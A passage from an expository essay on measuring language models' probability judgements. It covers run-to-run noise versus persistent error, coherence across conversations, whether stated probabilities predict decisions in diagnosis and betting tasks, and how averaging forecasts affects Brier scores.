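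- For an event and its negation, the noise share is 0.762/0.9 = 85%, so about 15% is persistent.
- For three or more outcomes, the noise share is 0.212/0.9 = 24%, so about 76% is persistent.

Even with unlimited runs, the sum of the probabilities for an event and its negation would typically still differ from 1 by about 8 percentage points, and the sum for several outcomes would differ by about 41.

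This calculation assumes that the baseline is a single run. Yuan and colleagues define it as the first of the ten runs, although they also call it an "ensemble mean" in passing. Their results support the definition, because they found a 76% reduction in noise, and going from an average of three runs to an average of ten could have reduced it by at most 70%.

The figures for negation imply a lot of noise, with a standard deviation of about 14 points per forecast, compared with a median of about 2 in Fezzi's cancer trials. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, because a few extreme forecasts raise a standard deviation much more than a median. GPT-5.1 also searched the web afresh in each run and could find different articles, which probably widened the gap.

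The persistent error is much larger for several outcomes than for a pair, partly because errors that cancel in a pair can accumulate in a longer list. A pull towards 0.5 would have this effect, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because stretching every forecast away from 0.5 reduced the squared error for several outcomes by only 5%. The two tests also used different sets of questions, since only 369 questions had a usable list of outcomes and 1,580 had a usable negation.

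All ten runs used the same wording, so any effect of the wording counts as persistent error here, whereas Potash counts it as noise. The 76% is therefore an upper estimate of what would remain after averaging over both runs and wordings.

A researcher could also force the forecasts to be coherent. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent pair is 45% and 45%. This removes the contradiction, but if the model's credences were 40% and 30%, it would replace a report that matched the first credence with one that didn't. Adjusting all the forecasts this way improved their Brier score by 2.8%, compared with 6.6% from averaging ten runs. Yuan and colleagues also trained a small model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them, which improved the score by 9.3%. They rewarded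 the model for accuracy about outcomes as well as coherence, so its outputs are better estimates of the correct probability, not of what GPT-5.1 believes.

### One conversation or several

Models give much more coherent probabilities when their earlier answers are in context. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about sets of related events, first in separate conversations and then in one. In separate conversations, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75% of Donbass, but only a 60% chance that it would control at least 70%.

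Across conversations, almost every model broke each type of rule in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, Gemini broke a rule in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one. The rate across conversations exaggerates the problem, because Filbry and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and counted any deviation, however small. A coherent model with slight noise would often fail such a test.

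They conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no common representation that persists between conversations. Coherence within a conversation is poor evidence about credences. A model that has just given a claim 35% can subtract to get 65% for its negation. If the first number was 20 points too low, the second will be 20 points too high, and the two will still sum to 100%. Fresh contexts are better for finding persistent error because the model can't derive one answer from the other.

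It is less clear whether answers in separate conversations should agree. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they should, because separate prompts only give separate estimates of quantities in one probability space. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing coherence within one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, since it isn't clear that different roles should agree. Both seem right if the researcher holds the role and the evidence fixed. But if the instance in each conversation is a separate believer, two instances can disagree without either being incoherent.

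If each instance's credences in the bill passing and failing add up to 1, so do the averages across instances. For example, if one instance has credences of 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 0.7 and 0.3, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. So disagreement among coherent instances can't explain average reports that add up to 1.12, unless the wording of a question changes the instances' credences.

The law of total probability lacks this protection because it multiplies probabilities. Suppose two coherent instances have these credences:

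| | z | X given z | X given not z | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First instance | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Second instance | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.46 |

The averages in the first three columns imply 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 for X, not 0.46. The residual is about 0.25 log-odds, close to the persistent part of Gemini's, even though each instance is coherent. But such large disagreements between instances would also produce far more noise than Potash found, so they probably explain little of the result.

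### Equal reports, unequal support

Two beliefs with the same probability can differ in stability. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) describes a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is therefore more fragile. The paper defines a belief's *graded stability* as the share of the model's other beliefs and open questions that would leave its probability above a threshold if the model took them as given.

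One study estimated probabilities by probing the activations of 12 open models, released in 2024 and 2025, instead of asking the models for numbers. The estimates almost never satisfied the rules of probability exactly, but the typical adjustment needed to satisfy them was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject. This is a good reason to measure the size of violations rather than count them.

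A belief's probability predicted less than half of the variation in its stability. The researchers then paired beliefs of equal probability and challenged the model on each one three times in conversation. Confidence in the less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the differences were small, and the 95% interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36. The evidence is suggestive overall but weak for most individual models.

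The amount of evidence behind a number also matters. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often a coin lands heads, treats every rate as equally likely, and sees k heads in n tosses. By Bayes' theorem, their probability of heads on the next toss is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

Under a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. If the next 16 tosses include 12 heads, the probability rises to 14/20 = 0.70 in the first case but only to 33/58 ≈ 0.57 in the second. Asking for the probability repeatedly before those 16 tosses would give 0.5 in both cases.

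*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond equally to new evidence when they have seen the same earlier evidence in different formats. Models saw 64 coin tosses either as a full record ("HTTH…") or as a summary of the counts. Both formats contain the same evidence about the coin, so new tosses should move both estimates equally. The researchers chose cases in which a model's two estimates agreed to within 0.02, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of six models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary.

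They also calculated what the old evidence was worth in new tosses. This comes from fitting

new estimate = constant + a × (share of heads in the old tosses) + S × (share of heads in the new tosses).

With m new tosses, the old evidence counts as m × a/S tosses. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, which gives 16 × 64/16 = 64 tosses. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the 64 old tosses counted as between 20 and 53 when given as a record and between 9 and 151 when given as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

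Those models answered without reasoning first. When three of them reasoned, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, and the same evidence was worth 58 to 67 tosses whether it came as a summary or a full record. Among leading models, both forms were worth close to 64 tosses for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, but GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full record. Reasoning also introduces a new error, because when a model miscounted the tosses, its answer followed the miscount. If every run made the same mistake, averaging would not remove it.

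## Whether stated probabilities predict decisions

A model's stated probabilities can be coherent without predicting its decisions. For example, a model might report a probability of 0.72 that the bill will pass and 0.28 that it won't, but refuse to pay more than 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bill passes. If credences are supposed to guide behaviour, a natural test is to compare reports with decisions. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' bets went in the same direction as their stated beliefs.

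A closer comparison of stated probabilities with decisions has to allow for preferences, since a doctor who worries more about missed cases will diagnose heart disease at a lower probability.

### Two tests that ignore preferences

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, derived two tests that require no assumption about what the model wants. Write p for the report, a for the action and θ for the outcome. The first test is

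a ⊥ θ | p,

which means that the action carries no further information about the outcome once the report is known. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% chance of heart disease, diagnoses it in 25 of them and rules it out in the other 75. In fact, 20 of the 100 are ill. If the report contains everything the model used, about 20% of each group should be ill. If 10 of the 25 are ill (40%) and 10 of the 75 are (13%), the model's choices contain information that its reports leave out.

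Risk aversion can't explain a failure, because an agent that is averse to losses, or gives small probabilities too much weight, still chooses on the basis of its credence. Among patients for whom it has the same credence, its choice can't depend on anything that distinguishes the ill from the healthy. Yamin and colleagues prove this for a wide class of agents, including ones that choose partly at random.

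The second test is that choices must shift in a consistent direction as the report rises. With two actions, this just means that the share of positive diagnoses never falls. The models in the experiment could also defer, and a sensible model might defer more often as p rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and less often after that. The general condition therefore gives each action a value d, which is how much better the action is for an ill patient than for a healthy one, and requires that

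Σ q(a, p) × d(a)

never falls as p rises, where q(a, p) is the share of cases with report p in which the model takes action a. For example, let d be 1 for a positive diagnosis, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for a negative one. If the shares are 10%, 30% and 60% at p = 0.2, the sum is 0.25. If they are 30%, 40% and 30% at p = 0.4, it is 0.50, so the model passes even though it defers more. Because the researcher doesn't know the real values, a model passes if any set of unequal values works.

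Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning. The tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. Each task had 200 cases and five repetitions. The models reported probabilities and made decisions in separate contexts.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of the first condition. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers trained an algorithm to predict the true diagnosis from the report alone, and then from the report and the action together:

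| Model | Average reduction in squared error from adding the action (95% interval) | Tasks on which choices clearly rose with the report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 2 of 4 |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. It was largest for heart disease, at 10% to 22%, and for Llama on diabetes, at about 30%. On the second test, six of the remaining seven combinations were consistent with choices that never moved the wrong way. In the seventh, Llama on fever, choices moved slightly the wrong way.

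A failure of the first test, which Yamin and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has information it doesn't report, can also result from noise in the reports. Suppose half the patients have a 10% chance of being ill and half have a 30% chance, the model's credences are correct, and it makes a positive diagnosis whenever its credence is above 20%. Each report is equally likely to be ten percentage points too high or too low. The patients with a report of 20% are then an even mixture of the two groups. Among them, those with a positive diagnosis are ill 30% of the time and the others 10% of the time, so the model fails the test even though its reports equal its credences on average. Averaging several reports per patient would separate the groups and remove the failure.

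Noise of this size is realistic. Yamin and colleagues report an average standard deviation of about 10 points between repetitions, although the true figure may be lower. Two reports with independent noise of 10 points would typically differ by 14 points, but when the researchers told GPT-5 and DeepSeek that they would be scored by squared error, the new reports differed from the old ones by only 7 to 11 points. Repeating the first test with the average of each patient's five reports would show how much of the failure is due to noise.

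Neither test can detect a distortion that keeps reports in the right order. If a model adds 12 percentage points to every credence when it reports, the reports contain the same information as the credences, and its choices still rise with them. Yamin and colleagues show that a model passes both tests exactly when a near-rational agent with some set of preferences could hold the reported probabilities as its credences and make the same choices. They describe passing as closer to failing to refute a report than to proving it.

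### One latent belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder don't assume that any single report is the belief. They infer one number z for each case from 16 responses, and then ask whether z predicts responses it wasn't inferred from. They had 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Patients from a US health survey, who may have chronic kidney disease.
- Werewolf, a game in which most players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model read the transcript available to one player and judged whether another player was a werewolf.
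- Social science survey experiments, for which the model judged whether the average response would be higher in condition A than in condition B.

Three of the 16 prompts ask about probability: one for a number between 0 and 1, one for a position on a five-step scale from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely", and one for a choice among five ranges. The other 13 ask for decisions. One is a plain choice, such as whether to recommend screening for the patient, and the other 12 set a standard in three different ways. Here is one standard in all three framings:

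| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Costs | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |

At credence z, the bet's expected gain is 4z − (1 − z) points, which is positive when z is above 0.2. If a winning bet gains r points and a losing bet loses 1, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, so the thresholds were 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

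They assume that numerical reports scatter around z according to a beta distribution:

report ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

The distribution has mean z and variance z(1 − z)/(φ + 1), so a larger φ means less noise. If φ is 20 and z is 0.30, reports have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. For decision j, the assumption is

log-odds of acting = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z,

with β_j above zero, so that a higher belief always makes action more likely. The model acts half the time when the log-odds of z are −α_j/β_j, which is its decision threshold, and β_j determines how sharp the threshold is. With a threshold of 0.20 and β_j = 2, a model with z = 0.30 acts in 75% of runs. With β_j = 10, it acts in more than 99%.

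Because z is unobserved, the researchers fit the model in two stages. First, they choose φ, α_j, β_j and the spread of beliefs across cases to maximize the probability of all the observed responses in about 64% of the cases, averaging over the possible values of z in each case. They use another 16% to decide when to stop fitting. Then, for each of the remaining 20%, they apply Bayes' theorem to infer a distribution for z from some of the responses, and use that distribution to predict the others.

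A decision can add information about z to what a report provides. Suppose, for simplicity, that z can only be 0.15 or 0.25, that the two values are equally common, and that the model reports 0.18. With φ = 20, this report is almost equally probable under either value. If the model also decides to screen the patient, with a decision threshold of 0.20 and β_j = 2, the probability that z is 0.25 rises to about 65%. Twelve more decisions would narrow the estimate of z further.

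### How well the latent belief predicts

The main test infers z from the three probability responses to predict the 13 decisions, and infers z from the decisions to predict the probability responses. Smolin and Wilder score the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different responses that the predictions rank correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. Of the nine models they tested, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, the capable ones scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and their latent beliefs explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the responses. Weaker models did much worse.

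The predictions also carried over to unfamiliar prompts. The researchers fitted the statistical model on two framings and predicted decisions under the third, or fitted it on two domains and predicted decisions in the third. For the most capable language models, predictions stayed accurate even when the framing and the domain were both new. Testing on new prompts matters because a flexible statistical model can fit a correlation between responses to two prompts even when the responses have no common cause. A model fitted only to threshold and cost decisions about patients and experiments can predict bets on werewolves only if z plays much the same role across framings and domains.

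A model can show high concordance without having credences. Any system that rates older patients with high blood pressure as more worrying will give related answers to all 16 prompts, even if its internal scale of worry is not a scale of probability. Smolin and Wilder accept a version of this for the weaker models, which they say can have degrees of belief not held directly as probabilities.

They also checked whether decisions carry information about the outcome that z leaves out, much as in Yamin and colleagues' first test. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5% on their scale. Because z pools 16 responses, this fits the suspicion that noise in single reports caused part of the earlier failures, but the models and the measure are different. The check is also easier to pass because z already draws on the decision being checked.

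In the best models, a single numerical report achieves over 90% of the predictive performance of all the responses together, measured as concordance above 0.5. If z inferred from the other 15 responses had a concordance of 0.95, one report would have more than 0.905. Asking a strong model ten times instead of once would therefore do little to improve a ranking of patients by their likelihood of having kidney disease. In weak models, a single report was much less informative.

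This result concerns only the order of the reported probabilities. Concordance would be the same if every report were 12 points too high, so it can't show whether the model's credence in the bill is 0.72 or 0.60.

### Thresholds, costs and bets

Decision thresholds carry information about the level of a model's credences. If a model follows an instruction to screen patients whose probability is at least 20%, and its reports match its credences, it should switch from declining to screening when z is about 0.20. It should switch at the same point when given equivalent costs or an equivalent bet.

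Smolin and Wilder show the fitted thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three framings. Qwen3 32B's were further away and Gemma 3 4B's further still, and both models' thresholds also depended on the framing. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, because risk aversion could explain it.

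These results are the best evidence so far that a leading model's reported probabilities are close to the ones that govern its decisions. Weaker models that seem to contradict themselves may still have consistent beliefs. If a model reports 60% for an event but refuses a bet that a credence of 60% would favour, both responses could express the same belief on slightly different scales. Averaging a weak model's reports would then estimate its belief on the reporting scale, and a researcher would need a separate conversion to predict its bets.

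Instructed thresholds gave a less tidy result for an older model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers told GPT-4o to answer a question only if it was more than T% confident, and varied T. They measured its confidence by token probabilities, adjusted to match its accuracy. Leaving aside a small effect of difficulty, GPT-4o declined to answer half the time when

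T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

The model declined to answer half the time at a threshold of 46% when its confidence was 80%, and at a threshold of 10% when its confidence was 60%. If it had followed the instruction literally, those thresholds would have been 80% and 60%. The researchers suspect that the model treats errors as worse than unnecessary refusals. The multiplier was 1.05 for a DeepSeek model and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B, so no single conversion from confidence to behaviour works for all models.

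### When penalties hardly change behaviour

Other experiments found almost no connection between stated confidence and choices. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let ten models answer hard questions or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost λ points, with λ going up to 100. A model with confidence c expects c − λ(1 − c) points from answering, so it should answer only if

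c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

This threshold is 0.50 for λ = 1, 0.91 for λ = 10 and 0.99 for λ = 100. The models answered nearly every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 51%. With penalties of 10 or more, only 19% of its choices matched those implied by its stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference.

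These results don't show that the models had no credences, or that their reports misstated them. A model that answers every question, whatever the penalty, isn't responding to the penalty, and its credences could explain its choices only if it were nearly certain of every answer. The fault may lie in how it combines confidence with stakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real credence might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does. The models are also older or smaller than GPT-5.6 Terra, and they had to work out the threshold from the penalty instead of reading it in the instructions.

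In other experiments, models abstain often enough that their confidence can predict when they will do so. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its own answer and chose whether to send it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The average gap was 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Confidence based on token probabilities did not reliably predict one better than the other.

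Kumaran compares two explanations of stated confidence. In the first, it is a noisy estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, and the model abstains when the estimate is low. In the second, it also reflects a separate readiness to stand by the answer, unrelated to whether the answer is right. To test them, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median score 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that the second explanation is right.

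The test is less decisive than that. If the report and the choice both draw on one noisy internal estimate, the noise will affect both, so it will predict abstention even though it is unrelated to correctness. A mistaken belief would have the same effect, because a model that is wrongly convinced of an answer will report high confidence and give the user that answer. Such a belief is still a credence, even though it is wrong. Kumaran does show that stated confidence is better evidence of what a model will do than of whether it is right. This supports using reports to estimate the credence that guides behaviour, but it gives less reason to trust them as estimates of the correct probability.

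Steering experiments suggest that confidence affects whether a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steering Gemma 3 27B's activations from low to high confidence cut its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. The researchers found the steering direction by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with cases where it barely did. Steering may therefore partly change the decision directly, so the experiment may overstate the effect of confidence alone.

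### Reports that follow the same reasoning

Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain, five times per case, without giving a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each reasoning text, which gave 750 reports per model and domain. The reasoning text accounted for about half the variance in reports on the same case (an intraclass correlation of about 0.5).

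The other half includes more than last-minute noise in choosing a number. The prompt that asked for the probability also told the model to give its reasoning first, so five answers after the same text could still differ because of new reasoning. The total share due to reasoning is therefore probably more than half.

Repeating a question after the same reasoning text does not reduce the variance due to that text. If reports on one case have a standard deviation of 6 points, and half the variance is due to the reasoning text, the standard error of the mean report cannot fall below 4.2 points with a single text. With 25 reports after one text, it is 4.3 points. Five texts with five reports each reduce it to 2.1 points, and 25 separate texts with one report each reduce it to 1.2.

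If the target is instead the belief of one instance that has already reasoned to a view, using the single text is the right design, and the standard error is only √(18/25) = 0.85 points.

A second experiment tested whether reasoning changes the model's beliefs or only the probabilities it reports. The researchers used 20 reasoning texts per case and gave the model all 16 prompts after each text. They then predicted responses after one text using either other responses after the same text or responses after a different text about the same case. Responses after the same text usually predicted better, sometimes by a wide margin. If the reasoning had changed only the reported number, using responses after the same text wouldn't have helped predict decisions. Something closer to a credence therefore seems to change from one line of reasoning to another.

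An average over many lines of reasoning is then an average belief across instances, which any single instance may not hold. It is a sensible starting point for predicting how a new instance will act. To predict the decisions of an agent that has already spent an hour on the bill, it is better to ask that agent.

### A biased report or a cautious choice

Smolin and Wilder's model assumes that reports are centred on z. That assumption gives z its scale, and the experiment can't test it directly. Suppose the log-odds of every report are 0.54 higher than those of the model's credence c, which turns a credence of 0.60 into a report of 0.72, as with the bill. The fitted z will then be 0.72. The equation for choices becomes

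α + β × log-odds of c = (α − 0.54β) + β × log-odds of z.

The two sides give identical probabilities for every choice, so the biased model is as predictable as an unbiased one and has the same concordance. The bias affects only the apparent thresholds. A model that follows the four instructions perfectly, as judged by its credences, will seem to switch at 8%, 16%, 30% and 46% instead of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%.

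Loss aversion would have the same effect. Suppose another model's reports match its credences exactly, but it weighs each point lost as much as 1.71 points gained. It accepts a bet that gains r points or loses one only if its credence c satisfies c × r > 1.71 × (1 − c). The thresholds for the four bets are then 8%, 16%, 30% (for r = 4) and 46%, the same as for the biased reporter.

Wilder argues in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour, so attributing beliefs requires some standard of what a rational agent would do. Neither of the two explanations in this case is bizarre.

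The three framings help to separate reporting bias from loss aversion. A reporting bias would raise the threshold by the same amount in every framing, because z is the same in each. Loss aversion should mainly affect bets, and perhaps costs, but not an instruction to screen at 20%, which mentions no stakes. Weaker models' extra caution about bets is therefore unlikely to come from biased reports. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were near the instructed ones in every framing, which counts against a large constant bias, unless the model was also bold in a way that happened to cancel it.

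If a researcher treats a model's reports as its credences, a bias in the reports will look like a preference. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, combined models' reports with their diagnoses to infer how heavily each model weighs a missed case relative to a false alarm. They found that all the models they tested struggled to describe the weights implied by their own choices. But suppose a model weighs a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm, and so diagnoses disease whenever its credence is above 0.20. If its reports are inflated as above, it will seem to switch at 0.30, which implies a ratio of 0.70/0.30 = 2.3. When it correctly states a ratio of four, its answer will look wrong. Yamin and colleagues checked that noise and other ways of asking for probabilities made little difference to their results, but such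 checks would not detect a bias common to every way of asking.

Betting against the event as well as for it would separate the two explanations. All of Smolin and Wilder's bets pay out if the event happens. Consider a bet that gains four points if the bill *fails* and loses one if it passes:

| | Takes the bet on passing if its report is | Takes the bet on failing if its report is |
|---|---|---|
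| Inflated reports, no aversion to losses | above 0.30 | below 0.87 |
| Accurate reports, losses count 1.71 times | above 0.30 | below 0.70 |

A reporting bias moves both thresholds up by the same amount in log-odds, while loss aversion moves them closer together. Averaging the two thresholds in log-odds gives the bias, and the distance between them gives the weight on losses.

An older method avoids the issue by offering the same prize on both sides. The model chooses between a dollar if the bill passes and a dollar with a known chance, say 65%. Whatever its attitude to risk, it should pick the option it considers more likely to pay. A researcher could vary the known chance to find where the model switches, which would be at 60% for the invented model. This assumes that the model doesn't prefer known chances to unknown ones. A second series of choices, offering a dollar if the bill fails,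 would reveal such a preference, because the two switching points would add up to less than 100%.

Written reasoning is a problem for all of these designs. Smolin and Wilder ask for reasoning before the answer in all 16 of their prompts, and the threshold prompts encourage the model to write down a probability and compare it with 20%. If the model writes "about 25%" and then decides to screen, the decision follows from a stated probability, and any habit that inflates stated probabilities will also make the model more likely to screen. The stated probability and the decision would agree, and the written number would guide that decision. But the agreement wouldn't extend to choices the model makes without writing a number, such as which of two leads to follow up first. A researcher could sort the decisions by whether the reasoning contains a probability and check whether the thresholds are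 as accurate when it doesn't.

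## Forecasts scored against outcomes

Once a bill has passed or failed, anyone can check a model's forecast against the result. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 or 0), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.72 scores 0.078 if the bill passes and 0.518 if it fails. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

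Averaging repeated forecasts improves this score. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a model, by default OpenAI's o3, search the news independently and each forecast the same event. On one set of ForecastBench questions, they compared a single run with three ways of combining ten:

| Forecast | Brier score |
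|---|---|
| One run, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Mean of ten without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |

The three combinations are practically equivalent. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the score fell sharply as the number of runs rose from one to five, then only slightly more from five to fifteen.

A model asked to combine the ten forecasts just by reading them scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, and its reasoning showed that it overweighted outliers. A supervisor that could also run new searches to settle disagreements did better, scoring 0.1125, but it had evidence that the ten runs lacked, so its forecast is a new opinion rather than an estimate of theirs.

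### Why the mean has to score better

Suppose two runs report 0.60 and 0.84 for the bill, so their mean is 0.72. These are the Brier scores:

| | Bill passes | Bill fails |
|---|---|---|
| Report of 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0.3600 |
| Report of 0.84 | 0.0256 | 0.7056 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.0928 | 0.5328 |
| Score of the mean, 0.72 | 0.0784 | 0.5184 |

One of the two runs always beats the mean, but nobody knows in advance which one. Someone who picks a run at random will do worse on average, by 0.0144 whether the bill passes or fails. That number is 0.12 squared, the variance of the two reports around their mean. The same holds for any number of forecasts:

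average of the separate scores = score of the mean + variance of the forecasts.

The last term doesn't depend on the outcome or on the value around which the forecasts scatter. The ten invented reports about the bill have a variance of 0.0017, so their mean scores 0.0017 better than the reports do on average. This would be true if the model's credence were 0.60 or 0.72, or if it had no credence at all. A program that reports random numbers between 0 and 1 has an expected score of 0.33, and the average of many such numbers scores 0.25.

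Alur and colleagues give the extreme example of a forecaster who reports 0% half the time and 100% the other half. A single report has an average squared error of 0.5, while the mean forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25. DeepSeek's forecasts for some cancer trials jumped in this way, and averaging them would halve the error even if the model was never 50% confident in any run. A gain in accuracy from averaging is therefore evidence that the reports varied, but not that the average has recovered a credence.

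The formula also implies that each added run helps less. With n runs, the expected improvement is the run-to-run variance times (1 − 1/n), so five runs give 80% of the possible gain, ten give 90% and fifteen give 93%. In the ForecastBench test, ten runs improved the score by 0.0042, which implies a variance of 0.0042/0.9 = 0.0047, or a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Unlimited runs would have brought the score to about 0.1135. These figures are rough, because a different comparison in the same report puts the single-run score at 0.1199, which would imply a standard deviation of 8 points.

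### Bias, information and noise

The Brier score combines several kinds of error, and averaging runs affects them differently. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, use a statistical model that splits differences in the score into three parts:

- Bias: the forecasts are too high or too low on average.
- Information: the forecasts vary with the outcomes, so that events that happen get higher probabilities.
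- Noise: the forecasts vary in ways unrelated to the outcomes.

Noise in this sense includes errors that repeat in every run, as well as variation between runs. For example, a model's forecasts might be 12 points too high on half of all bills and 12 points too low on the other half, with the same error on each bill in every run. These errors average to zero, so the model has no bias and the errors count as noise, but averaging runs would not remove any of them.

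Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events, and tested them on 965 others. Each version received a different reward for its forecasts. All five rewards were *proper scoring rules*, under which a forecaster expects to score best by reporting its real probability. The table shows how much each kind of change improved the Brier score, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated score:

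| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the probability given to what happened | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier score | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical score | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Extra weight on low probabilities | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Extra weight on probabilities near 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Lower bias was the largest part of the improvement in the first four rows. The untrained model's forecasts were probably too high, since only 28.5% of the test events happened and the trained versions reported low probabilities more often.

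Taking the median of five runs improved the untrained model's forecasts only slightly, lowering its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.110 to 0.107. Training with the Brier reward lowered them to 0.165 and 0.057 without averaging. For all five trained versions, the median had a better Brier score than the separate forecasts but a slightly worse calibration error. These differences in calibration are small enough to be chance, but no formula guarantees that averaging improves calibration, as one does for the Brier score.

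The version in the last row shows why the two meanings of noise need to be separated. Its estimated noise was higher than the untrained model's, but it gained less than half as much from taking the median of five runs. Its runs probably agreed more closely with one another, while its forecasts varied more across questions in ways unrelated to the outcomes.

This experiment also bears on the earlier suggestion that training on Brier scores might make a model's reports follow its credences. The reward depends on outcomes, not on the model's credences. If 45 in 100 such bills pass, reports of 0.45 get the highest average reward, so training pushes the reports toward that number. The model's credence may move to 0.45 as well, or only its reports may change. A better score is consistent with either. The five versions also ended up with calibration errors ranging from 0.043 to 0.095, although they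 started from the same model, trained on the same questions, and in theory had the same incentive to be honest.

### Errors that repeated runs share

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, tested how far repetition alone can go. Their system arranges evidence from documents into a network of causes and effects before it forecasts, and it calls the model about five times per question. To check that the extra calls weren't the reason for its success, they had DeepSeek-V3 forecast each question five times without the network and averaged the results. Across eight collections of questions, the averages were:

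| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.235 | 0.152 |
| Mean of five forecasts | 0.231 | 0.149 |
| CHAIN | 0.199 | 0.081 |

By the formula above, unlimited repetition would have lowered the first score only to about 0.230. The comparison isn't quite even, because CHAIN used nearly five times as many tokens as the five forecasts together and had access to retrieved evidence that they lacked. Of these two advantages, the evidence seems to be the one that matters. When Alur and colleagues forecast 64 markets that were still open, their system scored 0.100 with its search tool and 0.361 without it, a far larger difference than any they obtained by averaging.

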